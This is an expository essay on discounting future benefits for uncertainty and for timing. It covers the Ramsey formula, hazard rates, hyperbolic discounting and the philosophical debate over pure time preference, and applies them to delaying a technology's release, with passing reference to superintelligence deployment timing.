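# Discounting Future Benefits for Uncertainty and for Timing, and What It Means for Delaying a Technology's Release

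## Why a later benefit may count for less

Discounting means giving a future benefit or cost less weight than the same benefit or cost would have today. Governments do it when they compare a flood barrier with a road, and companies do it with almost every investment. The adjustment is usually expressed as a single annual percentage rate, but there can be several different reasons for it, and they do not always apply together.

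Take a treatment for heart disease that a health service could release today or in ten years. Someone who thinks the later release is worth less might give any of these grounds:

- The benefit is less likely to come. By then some of the patients will have died, a rival drug may have made the treatment pointless, or a war may have closed the hospitals.
- The benefit comes later. Suppose the same number of patients are certain to recover, equally well, on either date. A person may still care less about the recoveries that are ten years off, only because they are ten years off.
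- The recipients will be richer. If incomes grow, the patients of the next decade will have more of everything, and help worth a given sum will do less for them.
- An earlier benefit could be reinvested. Patients who recover now go back to work, and the money that the hospital saves on their care can earn a return for ten years.

Lateness is the only one of these reasons for discounting that concerns time itself. Probability, wealth and investment returns tend to change as time passes, but someone who discounts only for those reasons must give a later benefit full weight when the patients are certain to be there to receive it, are no richer than patients today and have nothing to invest.

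The Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He allowed that someone may reasonably prefer a present good because it is more certain, or care more about a later week because he will have greater means of happiness by then. In economics, Ramsey (1928) asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", but also calculated saving for people who do discount them. According to Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, the paper was forgotten for about thirty-five years. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, finds in it the origins of the theory of optimal growth that David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans developed in 1965.

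### Discount factors, rates and present value

*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves, 2017), a survey of the field, defines the discount factor for a future year as the most that is worth giving up now to gain one unit of something in that year. If a sacrifice of 0.6 units today is just worth making for one unit in year ten, the discount factor for year ten is 0.6. Multiplying a future benefit by its discount factor gives its present value, so a benefit of 1,000 in year ten has a present value of 600. The discount rate is the percentage by which the factor falls each year.

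The economist Partha Dasgupta starts from the other end. In Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, the rate is the extra amount that society would demand tomorrow for giving up one unit today. At 5 percent it demands 1.05 units next year, so a unit next year is worth 1/1.05 now, or about 0.95. Each further year of waiting means another division by 1.05, and this repeated division is compounding. For a benefit t years away at a constant rate r,

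discount factor = 1 / (1 + r)^t.

After ten years at 5 percent, the discount factor is 0.61. Greaves uses a continuous version, exp(−rt), which also gives 0.61, and taking 5 percent off the factor every year gives 0.60. The choice of version makes little difference over a decade, but the gap becomes large over centuries.

| Years until the benefit | Factor at 1 percent | Factor at 3 percent | Factor at 5 percent |
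|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.052 | 0.0076 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.0027 | 0.000058 |

Raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent cuts the weight of the ten-year treatment by about a third, but it cuts the weight of a benefit two centuries away by a factor of more than 2,000. Arguments about the rate therefore matter most for problems with very long-term effects, such as climate change and nuclear waste.

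In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had nuclear waste in mind, observed that a 5 percent discount rate makes one death next year outweigh a billion deaths in 400 years. The ratio at 400 years is actually about 300 million (1.05 to the power 400), and it reaches a billion only after about 425 years. If the discount factor instead falls by 5 percent a year, the ratio at 400 years is about 810 million. Parfit also said that at 10 percent the ratio for effects twenty years away is more than ten to one, but it is seven or eight to one. These errors don't weaken his argument, because someone who objects to trading a billion deaths for one will also object to trading 300 million.

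### Money and well-being

Compounding is uncontroversial for money. Ramsey explained that a person who can borrow and lend at 5 percent can always exchange £100 now for £105 next year, so he must value the two equally. His discount rate for money is therefore the interest rate, whatever he feels about the future. His discount rate for well-being may differ, because an extra pound does him more good in a year when he has less money.

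Economists make this distinction with the terms consumption and utility. Consumption is the goods and services people use, including things like clean air and safety that have no market price and need an estimated one. Utility is how well people's lives go as a result. A discount rate on consumption can be positive even if a year of happiness counts the same whenever it occurs. Much confusion comes from discounting pain or death at a rate that makes sense for money.

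Parfit's reinvestment example shows how an annual discount rate can give later harms too little weight. Suppose a policy risks causing genetic deformities, and the government will pay 100,000 dollars to each affected child. At a 10 percent return, it must set aside nearly the whole sum now for a child born next year, but only about 15,000 dollars for a child born in twenty years. Compensating the later child costs less, but the deformity is just as bad. Now suppose the government will never pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused. The lower cost of compensation is then irrelevant, but an analyst who had built it into an annual discount rate would still give the later deformities less weight without noticing.

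His other example is an airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. Visitors would lose some enjoyment in every future year, and any positive discount rate makes the later losses count for less. But nobody can invest the enjoyment of a view, so nobody loses a return by having it later.

The heart treatment is a mixed case. The hospital's savings and the patients' wages can be invested, so a ten-year wait loses the return on them, but relief from breathlessness can't be invested. Parfit advises counting the lost returns as a separate cost and leaving the relief at full weight. This seems right, though it takes more work than applying one rate to everything.

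He distinguishes two arguments for giving less weight to benefits that go to richer successors. The first applies when the analyst measures benefits in money, because the same sum benefits people less if they already have more, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. The second is that even an equally large gain in well-being matters less morally when it goes to people who are better off. Either argument may be sound, but both depend on how well off people are, not on when they live. If a country's economy does not grow for ten years, patients in year ten will be no richer than today's, and neither argument will apply.

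### The Ramsey formula

The standard way of building a discount rate on consumption keeps lateness and growing wealth in separate terms:

discount rate on consumption = ρ + ηg.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a person who becomes 1 percent richer benefits about 1 percent less from an extra pound. If η is 2, they benefit about 2 percent less. The rate of pure time preference, ρ (rho), is the rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later, with probability, wealth and everything else equal. Greaves and Dasgupta write it as δ.

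The formula comes from multiplying two quantities. The value today of an extra unit of consumption in year t is the well-being it will produce, relative to what it would produce now, times the weight on well-being in year t. At 2 percent growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years. An extra unit then produces half the well-being it would produce today if η is 1, and a quarter if η is 2. That is a fall of roughly 2 or 4 percent a year, which is ηg. The weight on well-being falls by ρ a year. Because the two quantities are multiplied, their rates of decline add, giving ρ + ηg. Ramsey's paper expresses the same relation differently. On the best path of saving, the well-being from an extra unit of consumption falls each year at the rate of interest minus ρ.

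A positive discount rate is therefore not evidence that anyone prefers earlier well-being to later well-being. A preprint of Greaves's survey, *Discounting for climate change*, collects the inputs that various writers have used, including those from the 2005 Lebègue report in France, Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics for the British government, and work by the American economists William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman.

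| | ρ (percent) | g (percent) | η | Rate on consumption (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebègue report, 2005 (first 30 years) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stern, 2007 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The French discount rate of 4 percent includes no time preference, which accounts for only one percentage point of Nordhaus's 5 percent. A benefit a century away keeps less than 1 percent of its weight at Nordhaus's rate and about 25 percent at Stern's. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to spend on cutting emissions almost entirely to this difference in discount rates. Most of the difference comes from growth and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

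Even the ρ column mixes time preference with uncertainty. Greaves points out that Stern's 0.1 percent represents the risk that humanity dies out. Writers often include extinction risk in ρ because a constant yearly risk and a constant time preference have the same effect on the arithmetic.

The Ramsey formula has no term for reinvestment. A rival method accounts for it by setting the discount rate equal to the return on other investments that society could make. If society already saved exactly the right amount, the two methods would give the same rate. Greaves argues that when the rates differ, the methods test for different things. A project that passes the Ramsey test is better than consuming the money now, but it has to pass the other test to show that it also beats the alternative investments.

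The growth term may not apply to years of life gained through medicine. Another holiday means less to someone who already takes three a year, but it is far from clear that another year of life does. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that as societies get richer, the value of extra consumption falls quickly while the value of extra years of life stays high. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites this finding in its discussion of earlier work. An analyst who counts the treatment's benefit in years of life and discounts those years at Nordhaus's 5 percent is therefore including four percentage points that reflect the falling value of extra consumption.

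### What a deployment delay changes

A deployment delay is the time between a technology being ready for release and its release. If the heart treatment is finished but goes unreleased for ten years, those years are a deployment delay, unlike the years of laboratory work needed to develop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same distinction for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by separating the time until such a system is technically deployable from any further pause that its developers or a government choose. His model assumes a single moment of launch, which he admits is a simplification, since a real release may be gradual.

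The harm from a delay depends on whether it postpones benefits or destroys them. Suppose the treatment gives each of 1,000 patients five good years whenever they receive it, and all of them will live to receive it. A ten-year delay then does no harm unless timing itself matters. With a pure time preference of 3 percent, the benefit counts for about a quarter less. Suppose instead that the treatment saves 1,000 lives every year from the day of release. A ten-year delay then means 10,000 deaths that a later release cannot undo. Discounting at 3 percent reduces that loss only to the equivalent of about 8,800 deaths today.

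Delay also changes who is alive to receive the benefits and how risky the release is. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. If he waits, a more skilful surgeon may become available and make the operation safer. But each day he waits adds a small risk of a fatal heart attack, and he goes without the better health that a successful operation would bring.

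Bostrom counts deaths during the wait separately, so his discount rate reflects only pure time preference and excludes the chance of dying before a later benefit arrives. Including mortality in both places would count it twice. With a 1 percent yearly chance of death, about 90 percent of patients survive a ten-year wait. An analyst who counts only those survivors and then adds 1 percentage point to the discount rate for mortality would value the benefit as if only 82 percent had survived.

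## Discounting because the benefit may never arrive

The heart patients' 1 percent yearly chance of death is a hazard rate, which is the chance per year of an event that ends a benefit or the lives of its recipients, given that the event has not happened yet. The event could also be a fire that destroys the only factory making the drug, or a government breaking its promise to pay for it. An uncertainty discount lowers the weight on a future benefit by the probability that it will not arrive, so a benefit with a 20 percent chance of never arriving gets a weight of 0.8.

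### From a yearly hazard to a discount factor

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, explain the idea with the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows, which also eat unripe berries, may strip the bush first. If the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, is constant, the bird should discount the meal at that rate.

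The proof is short. Suppose a benefit is due in t years and the hazard is a constant h per year.

1. Divide the wait into n short intervals, each lasting t/n years.
2. The chance that the event happens in one interval, given that it has not happened yet, is about ht/n. The chance that it does not happen is 1 − ht/n.
3. The benefit arrives only if the event fails to happen in every interval. Because the hazard is constant, the chance of that is (1 − ht/n)^n.
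4. As the intervals get shorter, this expression approaches e^(−ht).

With a hazard of 2 percent a year, the probability that a benefit still arrives after a ten-year wait is 0.8171 if the hazard is applied in yearly steps and 0.8186 if it is applied in monthly steps. As the steps get shorter, the probability approaches e^(−ht), where h is the yearly hazard and t is the wait in years, which here is 0.8187. A benefit worth V if it arrives, and nothing otherwise, therefore has an expected value of e^(−ht)V.

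This is the continuous formula for a discount factor, exp(−rt), with h in place of r. Someone who also has a pure time preference of ρ multiplies e^(−ρt) by e^(−ht) and gets e^(−(ρ+h)t), so the two rates add. You can't tell from the total how much is ρ and how much is h. You can distinguish them only when circumstances change. If a second factory opens and halves the hazard, the hazard part of the discount rate should halve too, while the time preference should stay the same.

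Many hazards change over time. *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky, 2011) gives figures for a 65-year-old whose risk of death starts at 0.81 percent a year and grows exponentially with age. The chance of living another 35 years is 5 percent, but it would be 75 percent if the risk stayed at 0.81 percent. When the hazard changes, the chance of surviving the wait is e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated over the whole wait. Here H is about 3, and e^(−3) is 5 percent.

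### From one lifetime to the human species

*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011) credits the economist Irving Fisher with an early version of the argument that people discount later rewards because they may die before receiving them. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, built this idea into a model of saving that later economists adopted as standard. When planning his spending, a person in the model weights his well-being at each future age by the probability that he will be alive then, and separately by a factor for impatience. If he earns no interest and has no annuity, even a perfectly patient 65-year-old will plan to spend more at 70 than at 95.

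Unlike a person, a society can continue indefinitely because new people are born as others die. A government therefore has no reason to give less weight to well-being in the next century because of ordinary mortality, but it does have a reason to do so because of possible extinction. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo, writing as Minz Woo (2013) in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, finds this argument in a 1979 book by Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, who defended a discount rate by citing the risk that outside causes would make the population collapse.

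Stern's 2007 review made the argument famous. Stern accepted the ethical case against pure time preference, so he discounts future welfare by 0.1 percent a year only to account for the risk of human extinction from causes other than climate change, such as a meteorite or a nuclear war. At that rate, the probability of surviving a century is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent.

People can dispute that figure with evidence about meteorites and wars. Larger values of ρ are implausible as estimates of extinction risk. If Nordhaus's 1 percent were an annual hazard rate, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century, and Weitzman's 2 percent would make it 86 percent. Anyone who defends rates that high needs another justification for most of the rate.

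### Less likely is not less important

Parfit agreed that improbable harms deserve less concern, but he thought a discount rate was the wrong way to show it. He distinguished how likely a prediction is to be correct from how much weight it deserves if it is correct. Predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, but that is no reason to give the correct ones less weight for being about distant events.

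Parfit's example is radiation that escapes from stored waste. If it escaped next year, people would have no adequate defence. Within four centuries, someone may invent a countermeasure or a medical remedy, so an escape then would be less likely to kill. A great optimist might even think the deaths a billion times less likely. Parfit accepted that, if this optimism were plausible, the optimist need hardly worry about the later escape, because deaths that never happen do not matter. But he found it indefensible to claim that the deaths would matter a billion times less if they did happen.

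He had two objections to using an annual rate as shorthand for the probability. The first was that it misstates what people believe, since it describes remote harms as less important when they are only less likely. The second, more serious objection was that it can give the wrong answer. Predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage for each additional year into the future, and some become more reliable. For example, a buried steel canister is more likely to have rusted through in 400 years than by next year.

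The radiation example shows how wrong a constant annual rate can be if there is even a small doubt about medical progress. If there is a constant 5.2 percent chance each year that someone finds a remedy, the chance that nobody has found one after 400 years is about one in a billion. But if there is a 1 percent chance that no remedy is possible, the probability that the radiation still kills can never fall below 1 percent, which is ten million times higher.

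The philosopher Simon Caney went further than Parfit and denied that probability should reduce concern about climate change at all. He wrote in 2009 that it makes no difference whether the probability of harm is 100 percent or 85 percent. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, observes that Caney sometimes limits this claim to violations of human rights, where it is easier to defend. It would be very odd as a general rule for benefits, because extending it to small probabilities would require a health service to pay as much for a drug with a 1 percent chance of working as for one that was certain to work.

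### When a probability can go into the discount rate

Parfit called it a mistake to discount for time rather than probability. Mintz-Woo says that choosing between the two is "a false choice". The chance that something has disrupted a policy grows over the years, so an analyst who discounts for probability gets a positive discount rate on well-being.

In the 2013 paper he had defended such a rate by appeal to responsibility. Someone who calls in sick is responsible for a colleague's extra work, but hardly for an unforeseeable quarrel between the boss and her partner. He argued that governments are likewise less responsible for effects they cannot foresee. This argument is too vague to yield a rate, and using it risks counting the same uncertainty twice if the analyst has already weighted the effects by their probability.

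The 2019 paper has a more precise test. It allows an analyst to discount for an event on two conditions:

- The event is exogenous. It lies outside the model that the analyst is using to compare the options, and its probability does not depend on anything in the model.
- Once the event has happened, the options no longer differ in value.

A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose policies A and B would produce well-being of a and b in some future year if the event has not happened by then. If it has, both produce w. Let S be the probability that it has not happened. The expected values are

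A: S·a + (1 − S)·w

B: S·b + (1 − S)·w

and the difference between them is S·(a − b). The term in w cancels. The analyst can multiply the ordinary difference between the policies by S and ignore the event otherwise.

Mintz-Woo sees the great advantage as not having to decide what w is. Writers who discount for extinction usually assume that the world has zero value afterwards, but the algebra works for any value of w, good or bad, as long as it is the same under both policies.

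His example of an event that fails this condition is a plague unrelated to the climate. The plague would lie outside a climate model, but climate policy may affect how many people are alive when it comes, and therefore how many it kills. The value after the event then depends on the policy, so w no longer cancels and a discount rate leaves out part of the comparison.

The philosopher John Broome prefers to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and a value, and add up the results. This method makes it obvious that the discount is for probability, and it can handle the plague example. Mintz-Woo concedes that the full calculation would be ideal and that the two methods agree whenever his conditions hold. He defends the rate as easier to use, especially when the alternative is to put a number on human extinction. He answers the complaint that a rate misstates our moral view by saying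 that a present value is not a moral view. For comparison, a coin toss that pays £10 or nothing is worth £5 in advance, even though £5 is not a possible payout.

So Parfit and Mintz-Woo disagree less than they seem to. Both would let probability affect a decision, and neither thinks a death matters less because it is far in the future. They differ mostly on whether to include that probability in the discount rate or account for it separately. Broome's worry about transparency has some force, however, because readers of a published discount rate rarely see how much of it reflects the chance that the benefit never arrives.

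Broome also objects that discounting makes the badness of an event depend on who is judging it. People who lived before Julius Caesar would have given the deaths in the world wars less weight than the deaths in Caesar's campaigns, which seems absurd now. Mintz-Woo answers that those people could only guess whether the world wars would happen, while we know that they did. This answer works for an uncertainty discount but not for a pure time preference, which discounts even deaths that are certain to occur.

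Mintz-Woo also estimates a rate for climate policy. He keeps Stern's 0.1 percent for extinction, then adds 0.01 percent for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and another 0.01 percent for the chance that people stay but escape the effects of the climate, perhaps by living under domes. At the total rate of 0.12 percent a year, a benefit a century away keeps 89 percent of its weight. He also gives a range for extinction and equates its upper end, 0.42 percent a year, with even odds by 2100. That is a mistake, because 0.42 percent a year from 2019 gives about 29 percent by 2100, and even odds would need about 0.86 percent. The two small additions are admittedly guesses. He thought AI had a negligible chance of freeing people from environmental limits, but allowed that the additions could exceed the extinction rate if technology advanced very quickly.

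### Four kinds of doubt about a benefit

An asteroid large enough to kill everyone passes the test in the case of the heart treatment. Releasing the drug does not alter the asteroid's orbit, and after the impact it no longer matters when or whether the drug was released. A smaller asteroid fails the test, because survivors with heart disease would be better off if the drug had been released. Even the large asteroid fails if the technology is a system for deflecting asteroids. The impact would then be an avoidable hazard, and the analyst should count the removal of that yearly risk as a benefit of release. Only unavoidable hazards, which continue whether or not the release goes ahead, belong in the discount rate.

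The chance of a rival invention is a less clear-cut reason to raise the discount rate. Suppose the treatment would save 1,000 lives a year until a better drug replaces it, which has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. Over ten years the treatment would save about 7,900 lives on average instead of 10,000. The 5 percent can be included in the discount rate if the rival's arrival does not depend on the release, but it may well depend on it, because a successful launch can discourage competitors or show them what to copy.

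The hazard should reduce the number of patients who get the treatment in each year, but not the years those patients live afterward. A patient whom the treatment saves in year three is still alive after the rival arrives in year eight, so the two options still differ in value.

Doubt about whether the drug works at all does not build up over time. If the chance that it works is 60 percent, the right weight is 0.6 in both year one and year fifty. A discount rate of 5.1 percent a year gives the right weight in year ten, but it gives 0.95 in year one and 0.08 in year fifty. This doubt can still satisfy both of Mintz-Woo's conditions, because the model may assume that the drug works, and if the drug is useless (but harmless and free), its release date makes no difference. The conditions therefore justify multiplying by a probability, but not, by themselves, using a constant annual rate. A constant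 rate also requires the event to be about equally likely in every year.

The risk of a catastrophe caused by the release itself does not belong in a common discount rate, because its probability depends on the decision. This is true even if the world afterwards would be equally bad whatever came before. A and B now have different values of S, so w does not cancel and the analyst has to specify how bad the catastrophe would be. Putting this risk into a common discount rate would also reduce the value of the option that avoids it. Any calculation of a release date therefore needs a separate term for launch risk, the probability that release today would cause a catastrophe.

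### An unknown hazard gives a falling rate

So far the hazard has been a known number. Suppose instead that it is constant but unknown, with even odds of being 0 or 2 percent a year. The probability that the benefit arrives is 1 if the hazard is 0 and e^(−0.02t) if it is 2 percent. The overall probability is the average of these two probabilities, not the probability given by the average hazard of 1 percent.

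| Years until the benefit | Average probability of arrival | Constant rate that gives the same weight (percent) | Weight at a constant 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 50 | 0.684 | 0.76 | 0.607 |
| 100 | 0.568 | 0.57 | 0.368 |
| 200 | 0.509 | 0.34 | 0.135 |

Discounting at the average hazard works well over ten years, but over 200 years it gives the benefit only about a quarter of the weight it should have. If the hazard is 2 percent, the benefit has almost no chance of lasting 200 years, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the possibility that the hazard is 0.

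Learning gives the same result. After a century without the event, the probability that the hazard is 0 rises from 50 percent to 88 percent, and the expected hazard for the following year falls from 1 percent to 0.24 percent. The rate falls only if the unknown hazard persists, because if the hazard were redrawn at random every year, a safe past would be no evidence about the future.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied this to behaviour. People in experiments discount at a rate that falls as the delay gets longer, and he showed that a recipient who faces a constant but unknown hazard should do the same. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the averaging. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight is exactly

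1 / (1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function. With a mean hazard of 1 percent, the weight is 0.50 after one century and 0.33 after two, compared with 0.37 and 0.14 with a constant hazard of 1 percent. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* assumes that people value a reward at its expected value, and k measures how risky they think the delay is, not how much they dislike risk or waiting.

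Dasgupta and Maskin object that the theory cannot explain why people change their minds. In February, most people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they put it off. They argue that in Sozou's model people should instead become more determined to do it early, because the task's survival so far suggests that the hazard is low and that waiting will not make the task disappear. This is not quite right if a single event, such as repeal of the tax, would cancel the task on both dates. The chance that the task lasts until 15 April, given that it lasts until 1 April, is then the same whether someone calculates it in February or in March, so the preference should not change. An unknown hazard does not produce the procrastination in either case.

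Their own explanation is that rewards sometimes come early. A blackbird may choose to wait for blackberries, which are more nourishing than raspberries but ripen later, partly because they might ripen early. That chance shrinks as the days pass, and the loss is greater for the blackberries because they are the larger meal, so the bird may switch to the raspberries.

Greaves warns that a falling discount rate can lead later policymakers to reverse plans that looked best when their predecessors made them. When the rate falls because the hazard is unknown, policymakers avoid this problem if they consistently lower their estimate of the hazard as years pass without a disaster. The reversals happen when they instead restart the same schedule each year at its original high rate.

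### Uncertain interest rates

In 1998 Weitzman published a similar argument about the discount rate itself. If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, £100 paid in a century is worth £100 today at the lower rate and £13.50 at the higher. Weitzman's method averages these two values to get £56.80, which is equivalent to discounting at 0.57 percent. Over longer periods this effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate. In 2001 he applied the method to the opinions of 2,160 economists.

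The numbers match those for the unknown hazard, but here the payment is certain to arrive and its value today is unknown. This makes the averaging harder to justify. According to Greaves, Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that one could just as well average future values. £1 invested today grows to either £1 or £7.39 in a century. The average, £4.19, implies an effective rate of 1.43 percent, which rises towards the highest possible rate over longer periods.

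Neither average is obviously correct. Economists tried to settle which to use by asking which projects would raise expected well-being, and Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's falling rate is right, though not about exactly why or under what conditions. This puzzle doesn't arise for an unknown hazard, because the chance that a benefit arrives is the average of its chances under each possible hazard, weighted by how likely each hazard is.

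The survey also mixed two kinds of doubt, since some economists presumably disagreed about future growth and others about how much weight future people deserve. Greaves notes that Weitzman averaged over facts and values in the same way, so his falling discount rate is not the probability that benefits will fail to arrive.

### Risk aversion and risk premiums

An uncertainty discount treats a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives as equal to saving 500 for certain. Someone who prefers the certain 500 is risk averse. The probability cannot explain that preference, because the discount already accounts for it. Greaves gives the example of a person who prefers a sure $100 to a gamble with even odds of $50 and $150. The risk premium is the amount the person would give up from the $100 to avoid the gamble. If η, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1, the premium is about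 $13. If η is 2, it is $25.

The premium depends on what is at stake and how well off the person is. Its definition doesn't imply that it grows by a fixed percentage each year, so turning it into an annual rate requires an extra assumption, as it did for the doubt about whether a drug works.

Commercial interest rates usually include both an allowance for the chance of default and a premium for bearing risk. Suppose a safe loan pays 4 percent and a company has a 3 percent chance of going bankrupt within the year and repaying nothing. A lender has to charge the company about 7.2 percent to do as well on average as with the safe loan, because 1.04 divided by 0.97 is 1.072. If the lender charges 9 percent, the other 1.8 points are the premium. A health service that used this 9 percent rate to discount the benefits of its heart treatment would be discounting for a bankruptcy that has nothing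 to do with the drug, and for the lender's aversion to risk. If it had already reduced the expected number of recoveries to allow for the chance that the drug fails, it would be counting risk twice.

For future harms, adding a premium to the discount rate has the wrong effect. A risk-averse person thinks an even chance of losing $100 is worse than a certain loss of $50, so an uncertain loss should count for more than its average size, but a higher discount rate makes it count for less. Greaves makes the related point about climate change that a higher η, applied to the whole range of possible futures, gives more weight to futures in which the people a policy would help are poorer than the people who pay for it.

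Some people also dislike not knowing the odds, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. Greaves describes several decision rules that allow for it. One judges each policy by the set of probabilities that is worst for it. If the hazard could be 0 or 2 percent and nobody can say how likely each is, applying this rule would mean assuming 2 percent for a benefit due in 200 years and giving it a weight of 0.018, instead of the 0.51 that comes from even odds. Such caution may be reasonable when nobody can justify the even odds, but 0.018 then reflects a choice about how to handle ignorance and should not be reported as the chance that the benefit will arrive.

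## The case against discounting for timing alone

To test whether timing alone matters, we have to hold fixed everything that usually changes with it. Suppose a health service has one dose of the heart treatment, which it can give to Alice this year or to Bashir in ten years. Whoever gets it will live five more healthy years. The dose will not spoil, Bashir is certain to need it, and he will then be as old and as well off as Alice is now. Neither recovery will earn a return that anyone could reinvest, and neither patient is a friend or relative of the person deciding. Anyone who still favors Alice because her recovery comes sooner has a pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, Bashir's five years count for about as much as 3.7 of hers.

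### Whose later years count for less

Alice and Bashir are both alive today, but a pure time preference can also apply within one life or between generations:

- A patient may discount her own future, by choosing four healthy years now over five that start in ten years.
- A society may discount the later years of people who already exist, by putting Alice ahead of Bashir.
- A society may discount later generations, by giving Bashir's great-grandchildren less weight than either of them.

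Someone could accept one of these attitudes and reject the others. A woman who spends her savings at thirty mainly harms herself at seventy, while a government that neglects the next century harms people who had no say in the decision.

Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, separates discounting times from discounting lives. Discounting times gives a year of well-being less weight if it falls later, even within one life, while discounting lives gives less weight to the whole life of a person who lives later. Anyone who discounts times also discounts lives, because people live at different dates. Economists usually discount times, so they must apply a single rate to the patient, the health service and the great-grandchildren.

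A release delay of a few years mostly affects people who are already alive. A patient who wants the cure soon is thinking of her own later years, and the health service is comparing this year's patients with those of a few years from now. After a 300-year delay, the benefits would go entirely to later generations. A short delay also affects later generations if it changes the chance of a catastrophe that would harm them or prevent them from existing.

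### Date and distance

The oldest objection, which Sidgwick and Ramsey both made, is that a date is the wrong kind of fact to change how much someone's well-being matters. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A difference between two benefits affects their weight only if it is morally relevant.
2. A difference in date is not, by itself, morally relevant.
3. So two benefits that differ only in date deserve equal weight.

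If this argument works, it rules out giving any weight to timing alone, whether or not the discount rate is constant. It counts against discounting benefits to Bashir as much as benefits to people in the next millennium.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Parfit supports it by comparing time with space. People often owe most to those who live near them, because these tend to be their families and fellow citizens. Yet nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at a rate of "n percent per yard". Distance matters only because of other facts that tend to go with it, and he thinks the same is true of delay. *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) quotes a similar argument from Caney, who compares discrimination by date with discrimination by race, gender or class. Greaves finds it hard to see why the value of curing a headache should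 depend on the year if the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deservingness are the same.

These comparisons are persuasive, but they come close to restating the premise. Broome, who opposes pure time preference, admits that its critics usually assume impartiality with little justification. Most people think parents may favour their own children, so impartiality isn't always required.

The economist Tyler Cowen tried to give an independent argument in 1992, using the Pareto principle that an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In Greaves's version, a woman could live in this century or the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next. Everyone else's life would be the same either way, so the Pareto principle favours the later life. But a pure time preference of 1 percent a year favours the earlier life, because a life a century later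 would have to be about 2.7 times as good to count for as much.

Broome points out that doctors can already freeze embryos, so the case has some basis in reality. He still thinks the argument is weak, because someone who wants to discount later lives will make an exception to the Pareto principle for cases like Sarah's. That seems right, but whoever makes the exception has to say that Sarah's later life makes the world worse without being worse for anyone.

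### Lloyd's defence of nearness

Lloyd rejects the premise that date is irrelevant. His main example is a person who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker and can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 residents of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 residents of another town in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would stop the earlier missile. He defends the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save, and that it sometimes requires saving the smaller number.

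This answer follows whenever the deaths in seventy years count for less than five sixths as much, and a constant discount rate of only about 0.26 percent a year is enough for that.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, though. People might evacuate the second town in the seventy years before the missile hits. A listener who suspects there is more than a one-in-six chance of this would stop the nearer missile even without any pure time preference. Lloyd stipulates that the missile will kill everyone unless the person in the bunker disarms it, but listeners may not fully believe that. Most of the second town's victims also do not exist yet, so some listeners may be favouring existing people rather than earlier dates. The case of Alice and Bashir is a cleaner test, and it is less obvious that people would insist on treating Alice.

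Ramsey blamed discounting on a weak imagination, and the economist Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty". Lloyd thinks this may explain why people neglect their own old age, which they picture vaguely or would rather not picture at all. It is a less convincing explanation for discounting between two towns full of strangers, because the later residents are as easy to imagine as the earlier ones if society changes little in seventy years.

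Lloyd also tries to explain why nearness in time should matter. At any moment, a person can still physically influence a certain set of future events. That set is almost the same for the person in the bunker now as for a resident of the first town five days from now. A resident of the second town, seventy years from now, will be unable to do anything about the years in between. The person in the bunker therefore shares a moral burden with the first town that she does not share with the second. Lloyd suggests that this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship or nationality might.

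This gives Lloyd a reply to the comparison with space. Suppose someone could save one of two people at the same future moment, one living nearby and the other on another continent. She can already influence everything that either of them could go on to influence, and those two sets of events are equally large, so the overlap is the same and distance makes no difference to her duty to save. Lloyd allows a possible exception for duties that involve no physical effect on a person, such as protecting an artist's legacy. Even there the effect of distance would be tiny, with a man on the moon losing less moral weight than a next-door neighbour four seconds from now.

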